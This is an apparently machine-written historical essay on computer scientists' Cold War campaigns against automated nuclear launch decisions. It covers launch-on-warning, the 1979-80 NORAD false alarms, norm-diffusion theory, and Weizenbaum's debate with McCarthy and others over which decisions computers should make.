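# Early computing professionals' campaigns against automated nuclear and military decisions

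## Background: nuclear warning systems and how norms spread

From the late 1960s to the early 1990s, some computer scientists, chiefly in the United States, publicly argued that machines should not decide when to launch nuclear missiles or open fire. Their best-known organisation was Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US group that formed in 1981, incorporated in 1983 and dissolved in 2013. The campaigners objected to plans for firing missiles based on computer warnings, to a Pentagon artificial intelligence programme, and to the computing behind President Reagan's proposed missile defence, better known as Star Wars.

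The campaigners relied on two arguments against letting computers decide whether to use weapons. The reliability argument is that computers may fail in ways nobody foresaw. The argument from principle is that people must not leave such a decision to computers, however well they perform. Its best-known advocate was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Better engineering could in theory answer the reliability argument but not the argument from principle. Both arguments lead to the human-authority norm, the rule that people, not machines, must make certain grave decisions, such as whether to use weapons.

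### From sensor to launch order

In the 1970s and 1980s, the US missile warning system relied heavily on computers to connect its sensors to the president. After false alarms in 1979 and 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater explained the system to the Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). According to their report, satellites would detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars would then track the missile. The two methods depended on different physical effects, so officers could check one against the other.

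The warning data went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha, the Pentagon's command centre, and an alternate Pentagon centre in rural Maryland. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and passed the results to the other three posts. NORAD began linking the warning systems into one network in 1972, according to the National Security Archive, a non-governmental group in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified documents. A radar in Greenland had already given a false warning in 1960, when it picked up echoes from the moon.

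The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so other sources of heat also set them off. Officers sorted real threats from false ones in a series of conferences between the command posts. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared what their screens showed, and the NORAD commander judged whether a threat existed. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences of this kind in 1979, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. If the commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order early steps to help US forces survive. Officers had held four of these since the start of 1979. The president would join only at the last stage, the missile attack conference, which nobody had ever convened as of October 1980.

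Congressional hearings in 1974 had established that no military officer could start the use of nuclear weapons without authority from the president or a successor, according to *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress of ways to protect a new missile. A launch order would travel to the missile fields as a coded message. In *Launch On Warning*, an article for the activist magazine *Science for the People*, Schaefer (1981) wrote that two pairs of Air Force personnel there had to match the codes and turn their keys within a few seconds of each other.

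All this had to happen within about 30 minutes, the time a Soviet land-based missile needed to reach the United States. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites of the 1970s raised this to between 25 and 30. The American missiles needed part of that time to leave their silos and get clear. A 1975 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision (National Security Archive, 2019).

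The Office of Technology Assessment examined the timing for a hypothetical future system. Satellites could report the number and type of missiles almost at once, but could not provide a good prediction of their targets until about 15 minutes into the flight. The president would then have five to ten minutes left. Missiles from submarines near the coast would leave much less time, since they could hit Washington within five to ten minutes of launch. The office therefore estimated that the time for a decision could range from zero to 20 minutes.

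### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" the same way, and most people used the two terms interchangeably. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a persistent critic of the practice, distinguished between them. By his account, commanders launching under attack would have waited for some confirmation of the attack, but not for evidence of massive destruction.

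Supporters of launching missiles before an enemy's warheads arrive argue that missiles in fixed silos are targets. If the missiles are launched in time, the warheads hit empty silos, and an enemy who expects this has less reason to attack. Harold Brown argued along these lines in 1970. Later, as President Carter's defence secretary, he supported adding a launch-under-attack option to the US nuclear war plan.

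Other insiders disliked the idea of launching on warning. Before the first warning radars were in service, a planning board of the National Security Council had doubted that the United States should ever fire missiles on the basis of a warning system alone, because missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled. Paul Nitze, a veteran of US nuclear policy, thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, advised cancelling the new option. He did not trust the sensors, and he pointed out that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. The government kept the option, and President Reagan later directed that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners very unsure of what it might do. The campaigners of the 1980s thus joined a dispute that officials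 had been having for more than twenty years, and they opposed a policy that the government kept deliberately vague.

Launch on warning is a rule about when to launch, and it leaves open who or what makes the decision. People on both sides of the later disputes often confused three jobs that a computer might do.

Officials described the existing system as one that *informs*, meaning that it collects data and displays it. In a 1980 memo to Carter, which the National Security Archive later released, Brown wrote that short flight times required a "semi-automated" system to combine readings from many sensors and show them to the national leadership "for decision". In a passage that Time reprinted, he conceded that the automated parts might occasionally mislead, but said there was no chance of any irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. Hart and Goldwater likewise said that the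 country depended on computers but was "not controlled by them".

A computer that *recommends* gives someone a conclusion or a ready-made response to accept or refuse. Schaefer wrote that the most common proposals for launch on warning left the president, or a stand-in, a choice of yes or no. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had objected in 1969 that such a system would need a "preprogrammed President".

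A computer that *triggers* a launch fires the missiles without anyone's approval at the time. The Office of Technology Assessment listed something close to this as a logical possibility, but stressed that it was not describing the system then in use. The president could choose responses to various kinds of attack in advance, and the crews of airborne command posts would carry them out unless the president stepped in. Engineers could also have the responses "wired into" the missile force. A power of veto is much weaker than a power of approval, because a system that fires unless vetoed will still fire after an attack has killed the president or cut the lines of communication, whereas one that needs approval will not.

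Schaefer's own article shows how easily the three were confused. She wrote that launch on warning would leave the decision "entirely to machines", and in the next sentence described the president's yes-or-no choice. But the mistake had a real basis. An official could truthfully say that American computers only provided information, and a critic could answer that a president with five minutes and a screen full of incoming missiles has little left to decide. Someone in the Carter administration also saw the difficulty, conceding in an internal critique that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but adding that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

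### Why computer scientists were in an awkward position

Computer scientists knew from daily work how large systems go wrong, and some had built military ones. Severo Ornstein, a co-founder of CPSR, had begun his career on military projects that included SAGE, a computerised air defence system. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of CPSR's first decade, describes how the group's early members read military planning documents and criticised them on technical grounds, pointing to the bugs and complexity of real systems.

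NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or a piece of communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records of such incidents before June 1980. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that electronic faults tend to be random, so they seldom look like a plausible attack, and several independent sensors are very unlikely to show the same false attack. People are good at correcting errors, but they also make highly structured ones, such as loading the wrong tape into a computer and starting a simulated attack. The risk is greatest when a person makes an error of that sort and the machine cannot correct it. Even a warning system with excellent components could therefore fail badly, and the office said nobody could set a limit on the probability of such an uncorrected error.

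The campaigners depended on the military they were criticising. Its money dominated American computer science and electrical engineering in this period, as Finn and DuPont point out. The military had also shaped the part of California where CPSR began. Lockheed's missile and space division employed 24,000 people there through the 1980s, nearly twice as many as the chip maker Intel. Engineers on defence contracts who joined a local activist group risked their security clearances, and some CPSR members lost professional opportunities. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center could avoid the pressure to seek funds from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and CPSR started there on an internal mailing list. Managers at the center did not support the activism, but they did not threaten anyone over it.

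Military funding gave critics both expertise and a conflict of interest, since researchers who had it could speak from experience but had grants to lose. Researchers without it were freer to speak, but officials could more easily reply that outsiders did not know how the classified systems worked.

Computer People for Peace, a network of anti-war activists in the computer industry, preceded CPSR. It started in New York in 1968 or 1969 (historians give both dates) and had about 200 members. According to The Outline's *Remembering the ’70s activist group that tried to save us*, it published a newsletter called *Interrupt* and called for a protest at a large computer conference in 1971 against computerised "social control", corporate racism and unemployment through automation. It also raised $100,000 in bail for a jailed member of the Black Panthers, whom the judge then refused to release. In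 1972 the group told Congress that its members could not honestly promise to design data banks that would protect the public. Computer professionals were thus already testifying to the limits of their own technology, though about privacy rather than weapons. The group had disbanded by 1974. Finn and DuPont list it as an early influence on some CPSR members, but its programme was much broader than that of CPSR, which at first concentrated on nuclear war.

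### How norms spread among states

Getting governments to accept a rule that machines should not control weapons is a separate task from persuading colleagues. The standard account of how governments come to accept such rules, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), dates from after the Cold War. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states or doctors, and distinguishes whether a norm exists from whether actors obey it. One sign that a norm exists is that those who break it feel obliged to explain themselves, as the United States did when it defended its continued use of land mines in Korea.

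In their model a norm that succeeds passes through three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. A tipping point divides emergence from the cascade.

During emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker behind the Red Cross, had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need to name and dramatise the issue in a way that connects it with what their audience already believes, which is called framing. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress while they used that term, because many people approved of male circumcision. They won far more support once they spoke of mutilation and violence against women.

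Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisational platform, such as a group they set up for the purpose or an existing body like the United Nations. The platform gives them information and access to officials and the press. A private group can rarely coerce a powerful state, so it has to use persuasion.

Lastly, they need states to take up the cause. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted a norm. Some states are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France may well have been critical to banning land mines because they produced them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. The support need not be unanimous, and the land mine ban spread although the United States refused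 to sign. It usually helps if governments have already written the norm into specific international rules, which make clear what counts as a violation.

After the tipping point, a norm cascade begins, in which many states adopt the norm quickly, largely because others have. At this stage, domestic campaigns matter less than states' desire for legitimacy, conformity and esteem. For example, twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls convention on women's rights, and 1930, but some 48 more did so in the following twenty years. In the final stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Professions contribute much to internalisation because their training teaches members what to value as well as what to know.

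Many norms never reach the tipping point. The campaign against alcohol did not, although many of its organisers had also campaigned against slavery or for women's suffrage. According to suggestions that Finnemore and Sikkink review, norms seem to do better if they are clear and specific, if they resemble rules that states already accept, and if they protect innocent people from bodily harm where the chain between cause and effect is short. Scholars disagree about these conditions, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody can explain why tipping occurs or predict when it will. The model is most useful for identifying the stage at which a campaign stopped, but is much weaker as proof that the campaign had to stop there.

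## Weizenbaum's argument that some decisions do not belong to computers

Joseph Weizenbaum set out the argument from principle most fully in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. His best-known examples came from psychiatry, the courts and the Vietnam War, not nuclear launch. He accused other computer scientists of asking whether a computer could do a task without first asking whether anyone should give it that task.

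Weizenbaum spent his childhood in Berlin and fled Nazi Germany with his Jewish parents at 13. According to *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), a study of Weizenbaum and his most famous program, he worked in the 1950s on a system that automated cheque processing for the Bank of America, and MIT hired him in 1963. At a RAND symposium in 1965, he told other computer professionals that they had to learn to say "I will not do this". According to the introduction to *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with him, he joined the peace movement during the Vietnam War and later helped to found CPSR. In 1985 he took part in a debate on missile defence at MIT.

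### ELIZA

Weizenbaum wrote the program ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s. A user typed sentences in English and the program answered from a script. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. This required no knowledge of the world, and Weizenbaum called the program a parody.

He had written about such illusions before. In a 1962 article on a program that played five-in-a-row, he remarked that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people. He proposed measuring the author's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on. He assumed that they would catch on, and in 1966 he wrote that a program's magic would crumble away once someone explained how it worked.

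Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA understood nothing, yet when he walked in on her using it, she reacted as if he had interrupted a private conversation. Some psychiatrists took seriously its DOCTOR script, which was a parody of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum thought that he had solved a limited problem, and that nobody could solve the general problem of getting computers to understand language, because everyday talk depends so heavily on context. Many people nevertheless took ELIZA for the general solution, as Angus (1979) noted in *Wisdom and Machines*, a review of Weizenbaum's book. *Can Should Computers Replace Judges*, a legal essay from about 1977, used DOCTOR to introduce readers to modern computers, then described a machine that would decide cases once programmed with the relevant constitutions, statutes and judicial decisions.

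Weizenbaum therefore treated ELIZA as evidence that people would credit a program with understanding it did not have, so they might hand over decisions long before any machine was fit to make them. Experts may make the same mistake. *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, in The New Republic, returned to the book after OpenAI's head of safety described having a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with ChatGPT.

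### The argument in six steps

Weizenbaum did not number his premises. Put in order, they run roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can set an upper bound on the intelligence that a computer could in principle attain.
2. People learn much of what they understand about human affairs by living as human beings, with a body, a childhood and other people around them.
3. A computer would necessarily learn about the world in a different way, so its intelligence, however great, would remain alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs.
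4. Within that range, good decisions require judgment, and the grounds for a decision matter as well as its result.
5. A computer might reach the right result there, but only on grounds that no human being should accept.
6. People therefore ought not to give computers such tasks, even if computers could perform them.

The first premise separates Weizenbaum from most other critics of artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought further significant progress in the field extremely unlikely. A machine that outperformed every judge or general would prove Dreyfus wrong, but it would not by itself refute Weizenbaum, who had allowed for such a machine from the start. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he pointed to passages in his book where he declined to set a limit on machine intelligence and called it wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers could never do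 something.

The second and third premises concern what Weizenbaum called socialisation. One of his examples, which appears in lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, is the emotional effect of touching another person's hand. He wrote that one needs at least to have a hand to know that effect. He gave little argument beyond such examples. He called the difference between human and machine socialisation so obvious that the question was ludicrous, and the preface to *Human-like Computers* criticises him for not bothering to answer it. This is a serious gap because everything after the third premise depends on the answer.

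The fourth premise draws on Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's short account of the book, deciding is a computation that someone can eventually program, while choosing is a product of judgment and can involve emotions and other non-mathematical factors. In this sense, a program can decide on the cheapest delivery route, but a judge who weighs mercy against the letter of the law is choosing. In a passage that Berry quotes in *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum denied that "judgment" was the right word for what a computer does, since its logic could lead to only one outcome. He did not keep strictly to this vocabulary, and elsewhere wrote that computers can make "psychiatric judgments".

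The last two steps come from one passage, which leaves unclear whether the objection is permanent. Weizenbaum wrote that a computer might sometimes get the answer right, though "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". That objection is permanent. A few lines later he wrote that, since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This is a claim about competence, and it would no longer apply if someone built a wise machine. Only the permanent objection is an argument from principle, and it works only if the third premise holds for every possible machine.

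### Vietnam and the automated battlefield

When Weizenbaum wrote about war, he often wrote about people who reasoned like machines. Early in the book he quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt on the officials who made and carried out American policy. She wrote that they prided themselves on being rational and "did not judge; they calculated". Weizenbaum linked this way of thinking to the Vietnam War, which he called murderous.

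He also told of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead (summarised in the St Andrews slides). Weizenbaum used the story to illustrate the "imperialism of instrumental reason", by which he meant the habit of accepting an aim and discussing only the means. The same criticism applies to the reliability argument, which also objects only to the means.

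Weizenbaum wrote that the chief sponsor of speech recognition research, the Pentagon's research agency, saw this work as a long step towards "a fully automated battlefield". According to another of the St Andrews slides, he named speech recognition as an application that people ought to avoid, and mentioned that the Navy might use it to control ships by voice and that others might use it to monitor telephones. In his response to McCarthy, he supported his fear of telephone monitoring with a 1975 New York Times report that the National Security Agency intercepted nearly all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States and sorted them by computer. He inferred that only technical limits kept telephone calls out. The report was decent evidence for his fear of eavesdropping, but it had no bearing on the automated battlefield.

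His other military concern was systems that nobody understands any longer. In 1972 he had written that when a machine gives an answer, no human is responsible for it any more, and nobody has a basis for challenging it. In the book he extended this point to managers, doctors and other decision makers, who could stop feeling responsible for results they could not explain. Berry's study of ELIZA notes that Weizenbaum thought even huge systems could be understandable if they were models of very robust theories. By that standard, a program that predicts a warhead's path would be fairly safe because it rests on mechanics, but there is no theory of similar strength for judging whether the Soviet leadership intends to attack. The St Andrews lecturer reads the book as including battle planning among the tasks unsuitable for computers, alongside law cases and psychotherapy.

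### The dispute with McCarthy, Buchanan and Lederberg

John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and directed Stanford's laboratory for it, reviewed the book under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He first circulated drafts, one of which (McCarthy, 1976) opens with the complaint that Weizenbaum's view was hard to pin down because he made extreme statements and later contradicted them. Weizenbaum answered a draft on 16 April 1976, and McCarthy responded two days later with *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist, and Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist with a Nobel Prize, were also at Stanford and reviewed the book. Both had a stake in the field they were defending, having worked on DENDRAL, a program that identified molecules from laboratory data.

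McCarthy listed as one of the book's main points the claim that computers could not reason as well as people. Weizenbaum replied that he had written nearly the opposite, and the text supports him. Lederberg (1976) made much the same mistake in a review he sent to the New York Times, which attributed to Weizenbaum a prophecy that machines would never match human creative imagination. The misreading is understandable. Weizenbaum described a machine intelligence that had no limit but would always remain alien to part of human life. This sounds like a limit, and he never said exactly what such an intelligence would lack.

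McCarthy offered people who are both deaf and blind as a counterexample to the third premise, that a machine would have to be alien. Their experience differs greatly from other people's, yet they develop surprisingly similar views of the world. The example weakens the premise by showing how much understanding can survive a loss of ordinary experience, but it does not refute it, since deaf-blind people still have human bodies and families and grow up among people who care for them. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), McCarthy suggested that a program might learn by experiment how humans operate and come to know more about them than they know themselves, just as people know more about dogs and apes than the animals know about themselves. This is a better answer to a claim about knowledge, but it is less reassuring about giving machines authority, since few people would want a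 machine to decide for them as they decide for dogs.

Lederberg found a "persuasive kernel" in Weizenbaum's idea that compassion and judgment need the lifelong experience of having been human, or of "having shared love". He thought it neither likely nor desirable that machines would have this experience, so many realms would remain uniquely human. He considered this argument sufficient, and dismissed Weizenbaum's further claims about the brain's unknowability as obscurantism.

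Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, was also partly persuaded. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), which he sent to McCarthy, he predicted an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer. He argued that a computer would be unsuitable as a psychiatrist or a judge because both jobs require sharing much of the culture of the people involved. But he called this a technical judgment, not a moral one. If he was right, the third premise supports a claim about competence, and a machine that acquired the culture would be suitable for either job.

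McCarthy agreed that a computer should not do what nobody should do, but he could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders but does terrible harm. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would necessarily come to see himself as a mere object. McCarthy quibbled that lobotomy does not cure anyone, because it destroys essential parts of the personality. Any harm Weizenbaum named could be answered the same way, by counting it as a failure of the treatment. McCarthy added that he knew of no psychotherapy program he would support, and that work on one was premature.

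Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) presents the argument as one about dehumanisation. Buchanan read Weizenbaum as arguing that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore whatever language cannot describe. On this reading, it is therefore wrong to have computers deal with human affairs. Buchanan thought the first premise was hard to apply, since people sometimes want to be treated as anonymous units, as when they vote. This is a good objection to a general ban on impersonal treatment, but it matters less to a narrower claim about sentencing or killing.

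In his draft, McCarthy attributed to Weizenbaum the view that science had led people to a wrong picture of life, and remarked that, taken literally, this would rule out medicine. Weizenbaum said that he objected to any system of thought, scientific or religious, that people take as the only legitimate one. He asked whether McCarthy relied on science to know who his father was. McCarthy conceded that he had misspoken and claimed instead that science is the main reliable source of general knowledge, though he admitted that this wording did not satisfy him. He still maintained that when the Defense Department feeds wrong assumptions into a computer and gets wrong answers, the fault lies with the assumptions and not with rationality.

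McCarthy's draft traced the book's style and assumptions to the new left, the radical movement of the 1960s. Weizenbaum compared this to calling people "pinko", though he also put "Defense" in quotation marks when naming the Department of Defense and described the department as bad on the whole. McCarthy agreed to drop or rewrite the sentence. He still defended the department, because he believed the country had suffered when scientists became estranged from defence, but he offered to stop defending it if Weizenbaum would stop attacking it.

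McCarthy worried more about Weizenbaum's habit of calling some research "obscene". He asked Weizenbaum to define the term and to say how a graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of it. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce projects that attack life, that substitute for respect and love between people, or that have irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. Buchanan also objected, saying that almost any interesting research has side effects nobody can foresee. Weizenbaum said that these were his own criteria, and that he was asking others only to have the courage to say no when an inner voice told them to. Leaving the choice to each person's inner voice did not reassure Buchanan. He was more troubled by a passage in which Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain a refusal. Buchanan argued that the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions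 if scientists give no reasons.

McCarthy proposed a debate at MIT on questions including whether a computer could ever understand humans and whether the speech research was immoral. In March 1976 Weizenbaum wrote to the social critic Lewis Mumford that many colleagues had thanked him and said they shared his concerns, though they had never voiced them in public.

### If the machine decides better

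If a machine's decisions turn out better by the standards of the people they affect, it is not obvious what anyone has lost. Patients might recover and be glad of it, for example, or defendants might agree that sentences have become fairer.

The philosopher James Moor laid the groundwork for this objection in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He rejected the idea that computers only calculate. Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula and chose a move. It adjusted the formula's weights over many games, until it beat a human champion. Moor thought the program was clearly making decisions. How well computers decide is then an empirical question, and in 1979 he considered it open for most kinds of decision.

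Moor also described how to judge whether a computer decides competently. If the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, its record of wins and losses is enough, but if they are fuzzy, as in grading essays, one has to examine its reasons. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, had more than 200 rules and could explain how it had reached a recommendation. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Moor added that a computer that surpassed people would very probably work on a different basis from theirs, so the fifth premise would forbid the machines that had proved most capable. He thought his position undercut much of the argument about what computers should decide, and quoted Weizenbaum as an example of that argument.

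Better design could remove some of the losses that Weizenbaum feared. People can challenge a program that shows how it reached its conclusions, as MYCIN did, and the law could hold someone responsible for what the program does. McCarthy's method deals with some of the others, because a therapy that leaves patients feeling like objects has not helped them by their own standards. Neither answers the fourth premise, that the grounds of a decision matter in themselves. People will accept that premise if they think that even a just sentence wrongs a prisoner when nothing that understands prison has considered the case, but not if they judge decisions only by results. Weizenbaum asserted the premise more than he argued for it, so Lederberg had some reason to call his arguments mostly "repetitious assertions of his personal faith".

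Moor's paper distinguishes ability from power, which supports Weizenbaum's argument a little. Many people may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Even superb strategic skill does not entitle a person or a computer to order a missile launch. But Moor added that people can delegate power to computers, so the distinction shows only that someone with authority must do the delegating.

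The objection is difficult even to formulate for nuclear launch. The people affected include those being attacked, who are unlikely to share a standard for judging the decision with the side that fires. Nor can a computer build up a record of correct and incorrect launches. McCarthy expected experience to correct excessive trust in computer programs, as it corrects other kinds of overconfidence, but a mistaken launch might leave nobody able to learn from it. Doubts about the computer's competence are enough to oppose automatic launch without the fourth premise.

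Missile defence is a harder case for Weizenbaum. An interceptor either hits its target or misses, and engineers can test at least parts of such a system. If a computer performed consistently well, only the argument from principle could justify the ban. The appeal to the whole person is also weaker in nuclear war than in a hospital, because a crew in a missile silo never sees the people it kills. Leaving the decision to humans does not guarantee that anyone has regarded those people as more than targets.

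### From an argument to a rule for weapons

Weizenbaum concluded that computers should not be given tasks that demand wisdom. His examples come from psychiatry, law and war, but they do not provide a test for identifying other such tasks. Of his criteria for renouncing research, irreversibility fits nuclear weapons best, because nobody can recall a launched missile. That criterion would also apply to launches ordered by people, so it is not a reason to exclude computers in particular.

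Weizenbaum later offered computer scientists a minimal rule at a conference working group on computers and ethics, according to Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), who ran the group: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". The rule is clear, but McCarthy had accepted almost the same one in 1976. It would forbid an automatic nuclear launch for someone who thinks every nuclear launch is wrong, but it would not help someone who thinks a president may sometimes launch decide whether a computer may.

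Berry's revision of the argument answers Buchanan's complaint about inner voices. In his 2024 essay he proposes calling a problem "uncomputable" when society considers it inappropriate for computation, whether or not a machine could solve it. The limit then comes from a public decision instead of each scientist's conscience. This also makes it less secure, since a society content to let computers launch missiles would not call that decision uncomputable. In his study of ELIZA, Berry defends another part of the book, which applies well to chatbots but hardly at all to missiles. This is the worry that a program which feigns sympathy turns what could have been a real exchange between people into an alienating one.

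Weizenbaum's readers offered more usable rules than he did. Kuipers wrote that until someone knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, a human must be responsible for anything a machine does. This comes close to the human-authority norm, though it allows a human to take responsibility in advance and then let the machine act. Buchanan found a stricter standard in Weizenbaum's book. He wrote that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. Under that standard, requiring a person's approval before any weapon fires (a "human in the loop") would not be enough. A president with five minutes to answer a warning would already need to know how the system reached its conclusions and where it was likely to be wrong.

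## The campaign against launching missiles on computer warning

CPSR began in 1981 as a mailing list at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center for people worried about nuclear war. Its organisers included Severo Ornstein and Laura Gould. Its members soon began meeting regularly with Stanford researchers and students, employees of other computer companies and local activists to discuss what their profession could do for nuclear disarmament. According to Finn and DuPont, they settled on the group's name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. Early the next year they registered it as a non-profit organisation, opened offices and started a newsletter.

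CPSR modeled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group dating from the 1960s. The doctors had openly opposed nuclear war while still speaking as professionals, and CPSR copied this approach and their structure of local chapters. As a non-profit, CPSR had to work mainly through education, and its guidelines ruled out lobbying for particular bills.

Doctors could speak with authority about burns and radiation sickness, but computer scientists had to work out what their expertise qualified them to say. Lucy Suchman, a co-director of CPSR's Palo Alto chapter, often led discussions of whether to argue that military uses of computing were wrong or only that they would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, a Xerox researcher and the group's first president, strongly favoured technical arguments, especially about the limits of computing. The group mostly took this approach in public,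 though its general statement of 1982 also deplored the use of its members' skills for weapons that added more to "our common peril" than to security.

The technical argument drew on knowledge that most politicians lacked, and people who disagreed about disarmament could still accept it. But Weizenbaum's complaint about disputing only the means applied to it, and opponents could reply that engineers would fix the faults.

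In an early advertisement in the San Jose Mercury News, CPSR said it believed that computer failure or human error, alone or together, "could accidentally trigger a nuclear war". Each had recently occurred in the American warning system.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, human error caused NORAD's computers to show a mass missile attack on North America. The data came from a tape of a simulated attack, but accounts differ on how it got into the live system. Borning (1987), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote in the survey *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that staff fed a test tape into a computer that someone had mistakenly connected to the operational warning system. Smith (1985) wrote in *The Limits of Correctness* that an operator had mounted a training tape on a spare computer, which happened to take over automatically when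 the main one had a problem.

The false data spread widely through the nuclear command network, and senior officers held a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, and missile bases went on low-level alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, which drew on reporting by The New York Times.

The alert lasted six minutes. Officers had some doubts from the start because tension with the Soviet Union was low, and the radar sites told them they could see no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The satellites did not confirm one either.

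Defense Department officials told the press that they had not thought the alert urgent enough to notify top government or military leaders, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). This is hard to reconcile with a later press article, reposted on the AI Incident Database, in which Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had the warning checked before deciding not to call the president. The same article quotes a secret message in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Carter that such errors must be excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

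The computer failure followed in the spring of 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A chip in the machine that assembled them failed and changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. The computers that analysed the sensor data were not at fault. But the system used none of the standard methods for detecting errors in such messages, and NORAD's own officers had no display of the outgoing messages.

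Harold Brown attributed three incidents to this one component in his memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980). The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. Officers recognised it at once as an anomaly and took no action.

The second incident was more serious. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, the screens at the Strategic Air Command in Omaha showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines, because his instructions required this on any indication of attack. The screens then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. Next the screens in Omaha showed land-based missiles on the way, and later the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines.

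Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were seeing different attacks.

Forces kept moving even after the officers had stopped believing the warning. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference triggers its own precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Near Washington, the National Emergency Airborne Command Post taxied into position for an emergency take-off but stayed on the ground, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

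NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error, and added a program change meant to recognise it. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. The change did not recognise it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Investigators traced the fault to the chip and carried out four analyses before ruling out tarnish on its pins. NORAD added error checks and a display of outgoing messages, and gave its test messages a format that nobody could mistake for an attack. The Strategic Air Command required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. To prevent a repeat of the 1979 error, NORAD set up a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal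 agencies for Congress.

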